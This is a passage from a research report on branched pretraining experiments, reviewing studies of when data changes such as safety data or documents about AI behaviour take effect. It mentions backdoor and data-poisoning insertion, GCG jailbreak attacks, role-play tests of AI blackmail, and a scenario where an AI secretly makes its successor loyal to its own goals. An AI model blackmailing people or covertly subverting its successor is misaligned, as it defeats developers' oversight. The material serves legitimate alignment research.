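Another argument for branching is that early training might be unstable, so two runs from step 0 could drift apart for reasons unrelated to the data. This argument is weaker when the recipe is known to work. Dahiya and Blondin's copy of a small Pythia model, for example, was close to the original by step 2,000. If the opening steps are the only concern, branching after the first 1% or 2% of training avoids them, so there is no need to wait until 0.1. Instability matters more for very large models, where one failed run can use up the whole budget.

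### Ten experiments in one training run

The compute for one branched arm can also run quite different experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) made ten changes to the data of a single run that started from scratch. Its main model was a retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name. Training it for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU hours. The 3,200 hours saved by the early Pythia branch would cover the whole run.

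Their design also shows how a from-scratch experiment can build its control from a released checkpoint. They began with the original starting weights and kept the original batches except for the data an experiment replaced. They followed the original learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the control, they took Ai2's released checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered its rate in the same way on unmodified data, so they had to train the control for only 10,000 steps, a tenth of a run. In this report's terms, they measured *E*(0) at a horizon of about 5% of the planned 4 trillion tokens.

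The ten experiments together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. One added texts about invented people and places to find out how many times a fact must appear in the data for a model to learn it. Another replaced 0.09% of the data with artificial arithmetic puzzles, which clearly improved the model's performance on them. Others added benchmark answers, backdoors, or strings that test whether a model memorises private text. For two of the ten, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the data but left the evaluation to later work, so the compute per reported experiment was 360 H100 hours.

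They repeated the design with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Most effects were detectable in the small models and grew with size. The gains on the arithmetic puzzles appeared only from 546 million parameters upward, so using only the smallest model would have saved money but missed them.

The obvious worry is that one experiment might change the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome *Y*ᵢ of each experiment *i* has the same distribution whether *i* runs alone or alongside any of the others. Checking this directly would take many full runs, so they used short branches from a released checkpoint as a substitute:

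1. They loaded the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at step 100,000, about 5% of the way through its training.
2. They trained it for 100 steps with the data of one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens.
3. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments, then repeated the process for each of the others.
4. They ran one more branch with all the data inserted at once.

The results form a grid, with one row for each set of inserted data and one column for each outcome. A large number away from the diagonal means one experiment's data affected another's outcome. To check that the method could find such effects, Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried it on standard benchmarks, many of which test similar knowledge. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference between their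 own experiments. The results were similar at step 1,000,000 and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

Each of these test branches would take about three H100 hours at the speed of the main run, so the whole check takes little compute. It covers only 100 steps, though, and could miss an interaction that builds up over a long run. The main run provides some further reassurance. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the general findings of five earlier studies that had each tested one change at a time, and the treated model scored 55.15% on held-out benchmark questions, against 55.51% for the control.

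The interference test could not include one experiment, which studied whether a model can complete texts it has never seen verbatim. Those texts had to be absent from the entire run, but the released checkpoint had already trained on them, and removing them for 100 steps made no significant difference. Any branch meant to test removing data has this problem to some degree.

Sharing a run suits small, unrelated changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that alter a large part of the data or target similar behaviours. This makes shared runs less useful for research on dispositions. Stories about trustworthy AI systems and stories about treacherous ones would presumably push the same answers in opposite directions, so they need separate arms.

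### Adding a data change to a finished model

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, address the cost of post-training instead. Their method, called grafting, needs a base model and the assistant that a developer made from it. They train the base model on synthetic documents, record how the weights change, and add that change to the assistant's weights. If Δ is the change, the grafted model is

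θ(assistant) + Δ = θ(base) + Δ + [θ(assistant) − θ(base)]

The right-hand side is the base model, plus what it learned from the documents, plus what the original post-training did. The method treats the two changes as additive, so one short training run can be reused for every later version of the assistant.

Nutter and colleagues tested how well this approximates the real procedure by carrying out both on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They midtrained the base model on documents about an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare, mixed with ordinary text, and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control went through the same steps with only ordinary text. They made the grafted model by adding the weight difference between the two midtrained base models to the finished control. For comparison, they also trained the finished control directly on the documents, which is the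 common shortcut.

All three treated models absorbed the documents' invented facts about equally well. The direct method had the worst side effects. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell to 3%, compared with 65% for the graft, 82% for the control and 92% for the midtrained model. The direct method also left the model more likely than the graft did to treat unrelated invented names as real, while the midtrained model almost never did so. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how strongly the model showed the animal-welfare behaviour, the control scored 29, the midtrained model 46 and the graft 72. The graft therefore changed the behaviour in the same direction as midtraining, but by about two and a half times as much.

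A comparison on a much larger model suggests a reason. Cho and colleagues (2026) had midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about good conduct and released versions from several stages, along with a control. Nutter and colleagues built a graft from these releases and tested how often each model used blackmail in a role-play scenario.

| Stage | Control | Real midtraining | Graft |
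|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Before post-training, the midtrained model almost never chose blackmail. Post-training undid much of that improvement. The grafted model kept nearly all of the improvement because Nutter and colleagues added the change to the weights after post-training. It is therefore a good guide to what the documents taught the base model, but very misleading about how the finished assistant would behave.

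Grafting therefore cannot show whether the effect of a data change survives post-training. Nutter and colleagues describe it as a way to see the direction of an effect before committing to real midtraining. Like fine-tuning, grafting also starts from a finished base model, so it cannot show the effect of changing the data early in training. To study both questions together, a researcher still has to train the model through the later part of pretraining and then post-training.

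## How the unchanged early training can alter the measured effect

The shared prefix can make *E*(*f*) differ from *E*(0) in four ways. The treated arm trains on less of the changed data, and it may start from a model that has already learned what the researcher wanted to keep out. Early training may also limit what later training can change. A partly trained model may learn either more or less from a given text than a new model does. Finally, text near the end of training can influence the finished model more than text near the start.

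Few experiments have measured both *E*(0) and *E*(*f*) for the same change. Most of the evidence comes from studies that inserted a text at one point in training, changed only the order of the data, or fine-tuned saved checkpoints. These studies can show in which direction each influence shifts the measured effect, but they can't predict the size of the error for a particular branch.

### Dose and prior exposure

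Under the linear guess, *E*(*f*) = (1 − *f*)*E*(0), every changed token has the same influence no matter when it appears in training. If adding certain documents throughout training would raise a test score by 20 points, adding them only after a branch at *f* = 0.1 would raise it by 18 points, and after a branch at *f* = 0.5 by 10.

The effect may instead level off as the dose grows. A common curve for this is

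*g*(*D*) = *A* · (1 − e^(−*D*/*c*))

where *D* is the dose, *A* is the largest possible effect, and *c* is the dose at which the effect reaches 63% of *A*. If *A* is 20 points and the full dose is 3*c*, the from-scratch effect is 19.0 points. A branch at 0.1 would show 18.7 points and a branch at 0.5 would show 15.5, so both lose much less than in the linear case. These numbers are illustrations, and no experiment stands behind them.

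Real effects can follow either pattern. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B from Ai2's checkpoint and optimizer state, branching about 99% of the way through training. They replaced 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents and used Ai2's released run as the control. They chose each inserted document by coin flip from a pair of similar documents and held back the other. One copy of a research paper raised the model's log-probability for that paper by 0.023 nats (natural-log units) per token, an increase of about 2.3% in the average probability of each token. Thirty-two copies raised it by 0.726 nats, about 31 times as much, so the linear model fits this outcome well.

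A test score with a maximum has to level off eventually, though. The effect of backdoor documents may also be far from linear. Souly and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs a near-constant number of malicious documents, however large the training set is, so a branch that still trains on that many should lose little of the effect.

The dose matters differently when the researcher removes data instead of adding them. A branch that adds documents only loses the part of the dose that would have come in the prefix. A branch that filters documents out starts from a model that has already trained on some of them. If *g* describes how much a given amount of the material affects the score, and *D* is the amount in the whole corpus, a branch captures the following share of the from-scratch effect:

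adding: *g*((1 − *f*)*D*) / *g*(*D*)

filtering: 1 − *g*(*fD*) / *g*(*D*)

Both shares equal 1 − *f* if *g* is linear, but they are very different if *g* saturates, because a model learns the most from the first documents it sees on a topic.

| Share of *E*(0) that the branch captures (illustration) | Linear | Saturating, *D* = 3*c* | Saturating, *D* = 10*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, *f* = 0.1 | 90% | 98% | nearly 100% |
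| Filtering, *f* = 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Adding, *f* = 0.5 | 50% | 82% | 99% |
| Filtering, *f* = 0.5 | 50% | 18% | 1% |

When *D* is 10*c*, the first tenth of training teaches the model 63% of what it could learn from the material. Filtering the other nine tenths then shows only 37% of the effect, even though the branch point seems early. Replacing text, as in the pronoun experiment, combines the two cases because the treated arm trains on new text after its model has already learned from the old text.

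The problem remains even when the model is tested on related material that the prefix didn't contain. Most of the text Banaei and colleagues inserted came from research papers, and the model also became better at predicting similar papers it had never seen. That gain was 0.042 nats per token, larger than the extra 0.023 from training on a particular paper.

Forgetting makes filtering branches more accurate, because the model may lose what it learned from the prefix before training ends. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested this for a single passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, in four groups that used the same eight random seeds. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one of the 256 sequences in the batch was replaced in three of the groups. The new sequence contained a 194-token passage about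 a real person in one group, a passage about an invented person in another, and random characters in the third. The fourth group kept the original batch.

Fifty steps later, the models trained on each person's passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other person's passage, by about 0.04 nats per token. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. This is good evidence of forgetting for the invented person, since their test would probably have detected an effect of the original size. It is weak evidence for the real person, because the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect.

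The effect of early exposure may also depend on repetition and model size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted benchmark data at intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B and continued training, with the original runs as the clean baseline. Both models gradually lost the benchmark advantage they had gained from the inserted data. Their forgetting curves matched when the larger model was allowed 5.9 times as many tokens, which is the ratio of the models' parameter counts. A pilot on a small model could therefore understate the error of a filtering branch on a larger model, where the effect of early exposure lasts for more tokens.

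If the model keeps only a share *r* of what it learned from the filtered material in the prefix, the formula for filtering becomes 1 − *r* · *g*(*fD*) / *g*(*D*). With *r* = 0.2, the 37% in the table rises to 87%. These forgetting experiments measured memory of particular texts. Knowledge of a whole topic may fade much more slowly, because a model learns it from many documents and then learns other things that build on it.

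### Path dependence

The dose models treat training as a sum in which the order of the texts makes no difference. Training may also be path dependent, meaning that early events limit where later training can take the model. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed a test for this on image classifiers:

1. Train a network for *k* steps and make two copies of it.
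2. Train both copies to the end on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Mix the final weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ of the two copies in varying proportions, α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, for 30 values of α between 0 and 1.
4. Measure the error of every mixture. The barrier is the highest error along the way minus the average error of the two copies.

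Mixing the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, because the networks can arrange the same abilities in different ways. If mixtures of two copies trained from the same checkpoint work as well as the copies themselves, the copies have stayed in one connected region of possible weights. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step *k* if, for two copies trained separately from that step, the error of every mixture was less than 2 percentage points above the copies' average error.

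Copies made before any training failed the test for every network except a very small one that recognizes handwritten digits. Some of the mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies made a little later passed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the network VGG-16 became stable after 1.5% of training and ResNet-20 after 3%. On the much larger ImageNet, Inception-v3 became stable after 16% and ResNet-50 after 20%.

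Copies made later in training also had less time to diverge, which could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained each copy of two networks for a full-length run, restarting the learning-rate schedule, and found the same pattern. The state of the network at the branch point therefore mattered more than the time remaining.

These percentages come from image models of 2019, so they aren't a guide to when a language model becomes stable. The copies also saw the same data in different orders, whereas research on critical learning periods comes closer to testing a change in content. A critical period is an early stretch of training in which poor data do harm that better data can't fully undo later. As Speck and Shepard describe it, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) studied this by training image networks first on blurred pictures and then on clear ones. Blurring changes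 what a picture shows and also how hard it is to classify, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If a data change acts mainly during a critical period, the effect measured in a branch that starts afterwards will be too small.

Speck and Shepard applied the interpolation test to their language models. Two models with different seeds had an average barrier of 4.93 nats, which means the worst mixture gave the correct tokens less than a hundredth of the probability that the finished models gave them. The barrier was only 0.15 nats between a model with the replaced sequence and its unaltered twin, so one unusual sequence 2% of the way through training didn't push the model into a separate region. Replacing that sequence disturbed training much less than a branch would, since all later batches were identical.

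The weights still moved a long way. By the end, the distance between a disturbed model and its twin was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The distance from the twin was almost the same whether the inserted text was about a person or consisted of random characters. A large difference in weights between two arms therefore doesn't show that the content of the changed data caused it.

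A new training phase may also have its own sensitive period. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested this on MultiBERT, a set of language models with public intermediate checkpoints, by fine-tuning from those saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. From all three, disturbances early in fine-tuning produced larger barriers than later ones. Fine-tuning differs from a branched pretraining run, but the result suggests that a well-trained language model may not respond to every later disturbance in the same stable way.

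Path dependence can change the measured effect in different directions. If early data determine which of a few broad outcomes a model reaches, a branch can show only what the change does after that outcome is set, and *E*(*f*) will tend to be smaller than *E*(0). But some changes might do harm mainly at the start of training. Very noisy text, for example, could prevent a new model from learning basic grammar, yet have little effect on one that has already learned it. Models in the same region can still answer particular questions differently, so passing the interpolation test doesn't rule out an altered effect.

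Stability also makes the arms easier to compare, since chance differences between them stay small. Banaei and colleagues observed this near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training, where Ai2 had run midtraining several times with the data in different orders. On documents that had not been inserted, two such runs differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 between documents. Inserting a document once had an average effect of 0.022 nats. The drawback is that even a precise *E*(*f*) describes the effect on models with this particular start, which models trained on the changed data from step 0 wouldn't share.

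### Changing responsiveness

The same text can also affect a model differently at different stages of learning. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) examined how readily OLMo 1B learns new facts at different checkpoints. Knowledge entropy is how widely a model draws on the information stored in its layers. The model's ability to learn new facts improved until about step 118,000, or 15% of the way through the training data, and then declined.

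This evidence suggests that a branch of OLMo 1B at 0.05 would skip a period in which the model learns facts relatively poorly and keep the period in which it learns them best, so it should lose less than 5% of the effect. A branch at 0.5 would miss the best period, so it could lose more than half of the effect.

Pythia 1.4B followed a path similar to OLMo's early training, but it trained on only about a tenth as many tokens and stopped short of the token count where OLMo's ability began to decline. The number of tokens may therefore matter more for this outcome than the branch fraction. But comparing these two models can't establish that, because their data and schedules also differed.

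The amount of early training may also affect how long new facts last. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers inserted invented facts at three OLMo 1B checkpoints and measured how quickly the improvement faded. The checkpoints were at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 5%, 15% and 45% of the run. When the inserted text had been repeated, the model's memory of the exact wording faded equally fast at the two later checkpoints, losing about 24% of the original gain with every tenfold increase in further training. If the fitted lines continue, the gain would disappear after about 40 to 60 billion tokens.

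At the earliest checkpoint the fitted rate was only half as high. This would mean that the memory lasts for trillions of tokens, which would be a problem for an early branch that filters data. However, the estimate is unreliable because the model's predictions fluctuated so much that a straight line fitted them poorly, and the researchers therefore left out most of their early values. As a result, the evidence is weakest at the stage that matters most for an early branch.

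For skills that build on other skills, a model with more training can learn much faster. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on artificial logic problems, starting from checkpoints at 0.7%, 7% and 70% of pretraining. Given a set of statements and a conclusion, the model had to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. A problem's difficulty level is the number of steps the model must look ahead to choose correctly. Training began at level 1 and moved up a level whenever the model got 98% of recent problems right. They recorded the compute each checkpoint needed to complete each level.

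| Level completed | From step 1,000 | From step 10,000 | From step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 83 | 43 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 259 | 203 | 28 |
| Highest level within a budget of 500 | 27 | 27 | 57 |

*Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The last row gives levels, not compute.*

The checkpoint from step 100,000 completed level 24 with about a ninth of the compute used by the one from step 1,000. The difference between the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 10,000 was large for easy problems but disappeared by level 27. All three runs used the same constant learning rate, so the falling rate of the original schedule can't explain the result. But Huang and colleagues had tuned that rate on the finished model, and an early checkpoint might learn better with a higher one. They also used only one random seed and trained only on logic problems, whereas a branch normally changes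 part of a general corpus.

If data of this kind were added from step 0, the model couldn't yet use much of what it saw early on. A branch that adds the data only after the first few percent of training should therefore show almost the full effect. The same may be true of some dispositions, since a model that hardly understands sentences presumably learns little about how an AI system should behave from stories about one. This is only a guess, because isolated facts and multi-step reasoning show different patterns in these experiments, and a disposition could follow either pattern or neither.

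### Recency and the learning rate

Late text has little time to fade but usually comes at a low learning rate, so the influence of any text on the finished model has two factors:

*w*(*t*) = immediate influence at time *t* × share that survives to the end

Here *t* runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If the influences of different texts add up, the share of the full effect that a branch measures equals the share of the area under *w* that lies after *f*. A constant *w* gives the earlier linear model. If *w* rises in proportion to *t*, the branch measures 1 − *f*² of the effect, which is 99% for *f* = 0.1 and 75% for *f* = 0.5. If *w* falls linearly to zero at the end of training, the branch measures (1 − *f*)² of the effect, which is 81% for *f* = 0.1 and 25% for *f* = 0.5.

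Banaei and colleagues measured both parts of *w* in their midtraining experiment. They scored the documents at checkpoints throughout the stage, as the learning rate fell steadily to zero over 23,852 updates.

| When the document came | Gain at the first checkpoint afterwards | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 nats per token | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 nats per token | 82% |

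Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 nats in both rows. Early documents had a larger immediate influence than late ones, but most of it faded, whereas most of the late documents' influence survived. Someone who looked only at the finished model would have concluded that it forgot almost nothing. The surviving shares are upper limits because some of the gain had already faded by the first checkpoint, which came on average about 500 updates after the model trained on a document.

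Banaei and colleagues point out that the balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. It would probably differ in a branch that starts early and stops soon afterwards. The learning rate stays high throughout such a branch, and the effect of the changed data has little time to fade, so the measured effect may be much larger than the effect the same batches would have on a finished model.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, show how much the schedule can matter. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, mostly general web text, with 4 million tokens from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction-following examples). To compare two training plans, they estimated how many times as much target data the worse plan would need to match the better one.

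When the mathematics data came at the end of training, lowering the learning rate only during the last 10% of the run made the data 28 times as effective as lowering the rate gradually throughout. A gradual decline leaves the rate close to zero when the last data arrive, whereas with a short, steep decline the model still learns quickly in the final stage, so data placed there have an unusually strong influence. A branch that stops before such a stage therefore misses the most influential part of its dose.

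Even with the short decline, placing all the target data at the end wasn't always best. Kotha and Liang first mixed general text into the final stage, which improved the plan, and then also let some of the target data come earlier.

| Target domain | General text mixed into the end | Some target data also moved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Following instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

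*Effectiveness of the target data compared with placing all of it at the end, unmixed.*

Early exposure more than doubled the benefit of the same four million tokens for instruction following, but it made no difference to the best result for code. A run that introduces data late can therefore miss some of its benefit, even when the total number of tokens stays the same.

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2026), Liu, Neubig and Xiong ran one of the closest experiments to a series of branches, because they varied when the data change began. They pretrained small Pythia-type models from scratch on 128 billion tokens of web text and began mixing in computer code at different points, from about 12 billion to 105 billion tokens, so *f* ran from about 0.1 to 0.8. Code made up 10% to 80% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code and measured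 how well the models predicted more Python code.

With the earliest start, a mixture of 80% code gave the best results. With the latest start, the same mixture did substantially worse than one with only 10% code. Raising the share of code to make up for lost time also failed, as a comparison of three of their settings shows:

| Start of the code mixture | Share of code | Total code seen |
|---|---|---|
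| 42 billion tokens | 10% | about 8.6 billion tokens |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | about 13 billion tokens |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | about 13 billion tokens |

Results became worse from the first setting to the last, although the models in the later two saw about 50% more code, so seeing less code can't explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had lost plasticity, the ability to adapt to new kinds of data. The learning rate also fell along a cosine curve, so updates were small by the time the models saw the late data. But a low learning rate alone wouldn't explain why a late mixture with more code did worse than one with less. An abrupt change of data with too little time to adjust could be part of the reason.

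In another comparison, they mixed 20% code into the data of a 160-million-parameter model from 12.6 billion tokens onward. This lowered its loss on Python code by 0.18 compared with a model that had no code phase. Switching entirely to code at 83 billion tokens lowered the loss by only 0.095, even though that model saw about twice as much code. The late switch also removed the general text, so timing wasn't the only difference. Still, both results suggest that code doesn't help more simply because the model saw it more recently, and branching late in this setting would have underestimated the value of introducing code early.

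How long a branch has to run also depends on the outcome being measured. In the 160-million-parameter model, the advantage on code appeared soon after the mixture began at step 6,000. The model also forgot less general text when fine-tuned on code, but this benefit became visible only after about step 20,000 of 61,000. A short branch would have shown only the advantage on code.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied how much of the post-training data the models had already seen in pretraining, and found that earlier exposure made them forget less of it during later fine-tuning. *Mix Early, Forget Less* tests the same idea and reports substantial benefits when the relevant data makes up only a few percent of the pretraining mixture.

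Weaker evidence comes from a larger released model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports that when this assistant was fine-tuned on a chemistry collection, it forgot least about the instruction examples that the base model had already predicted best. Familiarity from pretraining could be the cause, but those examples may simply have been easier in themselves.

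The effects of late exposure don't always fade quickly in further training. Banaei and colleagues put both their treated model and its control through Ai2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect on text prediction remained. They had added all their documents in the last stage of base-model training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect of earlier exposure would have lasted better.

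## What happened when safety data started at different times

Three studies of safety training varied when the changed data began but kept the kind of data the same. Each also trained a model on the changed data from step 0, so the later starts can be compared with training from scratch. Their results differ on whether a late start weakens the effect. This may be partly because of the data the models were trained on before the change, and partly because of how the researchers tested them afterwards.

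### Labels on unwanted text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether correcting a model's behaviour works better during pretraining than afterwards. They used small models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence in the corpus, and a marker before each sentence shows whether its rating was good or bad. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but they are labelled as bad. To generate text with the finished model, the researchers begin the prompt with the marker for good. They tested the method on toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. When the labels were used from the first training step, the average toxicity score of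 the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model.

For the late starts, they took checkpoints from their ordinary runs at 50% and 90% of training and switched to labelled data, keeping the original data order. These are true branches, at *f* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.9. The models' text contained the following amounts of personal information, in detected items per character:

- labels from step 0: 0.0013
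- labels from 50%: 0.0018
- labels from 90%: 0.0023

The halfway start therefore left 38% more personal information in the output than labelling throughout, and the start at 90% left 77% more. (The paper's text links the last score to 3.3 billion tokens of late training, apparently a slip for the roughly 330 million in the last tenth.)

The model trained with labels from step 0 also resisted attack better than a late-labelled model. A second language model wrote prompts meant to draw out personal information, and in each round it used earlier successful prompts as examples for new ones. The model with labels from step 0 took ten rounds to reach the average score that the late-labelled model reached after one.

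The late runs did worse even though they had an advantage that a branch normally lacks. Korbak and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule for them, so the labelled data probably produced larger updates than the original schedule would have allowed at that point.

The score rises by 0.0005 when labelling starts halfway through training instead of at step 0, and by another 0.0005 when it starts at 90%, so the increase is close to linear. If it is also linear near the beginning, labelling from *f* = 0.1 would give a score of about 0.0014, or 8% more personal information than labelling from step 0. However, Korbak and colleagues didn't test a start that early, and three points from one small model are weak evidence of a linear trend.

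Before the switch, these models had trained on unlabelled text from the Pile, the collection also used to train Pythia. Like a branch from a released checkpoint, they had therefore already learned to imitate the unwanted text.

### Safety data after a clean start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Safety data started at step 0, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each run used 32 H100s for six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU hours.

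They used safety data that an earlier project had made from harmful web pages in three ways:

- A language model rewrote pages to keep the useful information but explain why the conduct they describe is dangerous.
- It turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and receives a refusal.
- Other harmful text stayed in the corpus with a warning marker scattered through it, at about one in twenty token positions.

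Sam and colleagues trained one set of models with all three kinds and another without the warning markers.

The markers allow the model's own ability to recognise harmful text to steer its output. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely tokens. A safety-aware search called SafeBeam instead develops ten continuations side by side and discards the half in which the model gives the warning marker the highest probability of coming next.

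Sam and colleagues tested the models at three stages. They first gave the base models the openings of harmful texts to see whether the models would complete them. After giving the models instruction training that included refusals, they tested them on four standard sets of harmful requests. They then trained the models for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again. Training on harmless data like this often weakens a model's refusals. In a separate test, they used an algorithm called GCG to find a string of tokens that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

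All these tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful output. The table shows which start time gave the lowest rate.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

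Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received safety data was the least safe, although it had trained only on text rated as safe. If this model is the control, starting safety data at 20% or 60% had a larger effect than starting it at step 0. The measured approximation error then has the opposite sign from *E*(0), at least for the average of the tests on these models.

SafeBeam probably works better with an early start because it relies on a single prediction, the probability of the warning marker. A model that trains on markers for the whole run gets more training on that prediction. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe text using only the model's internal activations. The classifiers did best on models that had seen markers from step 0, which supports this explanation.

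Ordinary sampling does not use the marker's probability, so better recognition of harmful text does not necessarily lead to safer answers. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before it sees the safety data, because it might otherwise learn only shallow rules. The GCG results also complicate the account of SafeBeam, because the later starts were safer in those results even though SafeBeam's search still depends on recognising harmful text.

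Models that started on safety data earlier also trained on more of it. The model that started at step 0 trained on the modified mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for the 20% start and 240 billion for the 60% start. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more safety data didn't consistently give a safer model. Their results rule out the idea that more is always better, but they would look the same if 480 billion tokens were a better amount than 600 billion regardless of timing. To separate the effects of timing and amount, an experiment would have to give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only their timing.

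The safety data also affected accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 12.7% with the start at 0%, 10.0% at 20%, 5.8% at 60%, and 6.0% without safety data. Attack success could depend partly on such differences in ability, because a more capable model can follow a harmful request more competently. Refusing everything doesn't explain the safety gains, since with ordinary sampling the models with early starts complied slightly more often with harmless requests than those with late starts.

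The variation that Sam and colleagues report for ordinary sampling comes from generating answers five times. It doesn't show how much the results would differ if they trained each model again.

The 20% start is the closest any of these studies comes to an early branch, but the data used before that point was very different from a released model's. Until the safety data was added, the model had trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. An early checkpoint of Pythia or OLMo has already trained on harmful pages with no warning or explanation. Waiting to add safety data could then have no benefit, or could make the results worse.

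Korbak and colleagues' results suggest that an unfiltered prefix might matter, since their models had trained on unlabelled harmful text and did worse with each delay. The two studies also differ in model size, type of label and outcome, so the prefix may not be why their results disagree. A more direct test would repeat the 20% start after an unfiltered prefix and leave everything else unchanged.

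### Documents about AI behaviour

The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, but only very late alternatives to starting at step 0. The researchers generated documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, and added them in one of three ways:

- **Throughout training:** about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, making up 1% of the data.
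- **Midtraining only:** about 500 million tokens, again 1% of the data, from *f* = 0.91.
- **A final extra stage:** 500 million tokens, mixed half and half with ordinary data in 1 billion further tokens after midtraining.

The two late versions branch from a public model, the pretraining checkpoint released by the Deep Ignorance project. But their safety data comes at the very end of base-model training, and they get only about an eleventh as much of it as the full-length version.

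To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often the model picks the bad action. The rates below are for the 2,671 scenarios that the added documents also covered.

| Model | No added documents | Throughout | Midtraining | Final stage |
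|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.7% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| After post-training | 34.9% | 13.2% | 24.2% | 15.2% |
| The same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless | 33.5% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

In the base models, documents added later in training had a stronger effect despite the much smaller dose. The order was the same on the other 1,503 scenarios, for which the researchers had generated no documents, with rates of 5.9%, 4.3% and 0.6%. A researcher who tested only base models would conclude that adding documents at the end of training works best.

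Post-training changed the ranking of the versions. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the midtraining version kept about half of the from-scratch effect. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, it kept about 81%. The paper's summary that documents added late give most of the benefit is true of the base models, but for the assistant it depends on the prompt.

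Adding synthetic documents in the final stage worked better than adding them in midtraining, even though both stages used the same amount of synthetic text. One possible reason is that the documents made up half of the data in the final stage but only 1% in midtraining. They also came closer to the end of training. The final stage also had its own learning-rate schedule, with the same peak as midtraining, so the model could still change a good deal. The branch fraction alone doesn't capture any of these differences.

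It is also unclear whether the documents work better throughout training or in the final stage. The difference of 2 percentage points after post-training is small compared with how much the rates varied between wordings of the questions. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed, documents in the final stage worked better without a system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but documents throughout worked better with a prompt that told the model it was an AI assistant (10.6% against 14.5%). On the scenarios the documents covered, midtraining alone was the least effective of the three with either corpus and under all four prompts.

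The most worrying result for late branches comes from a second set of documents, in which AI systems behave badly.

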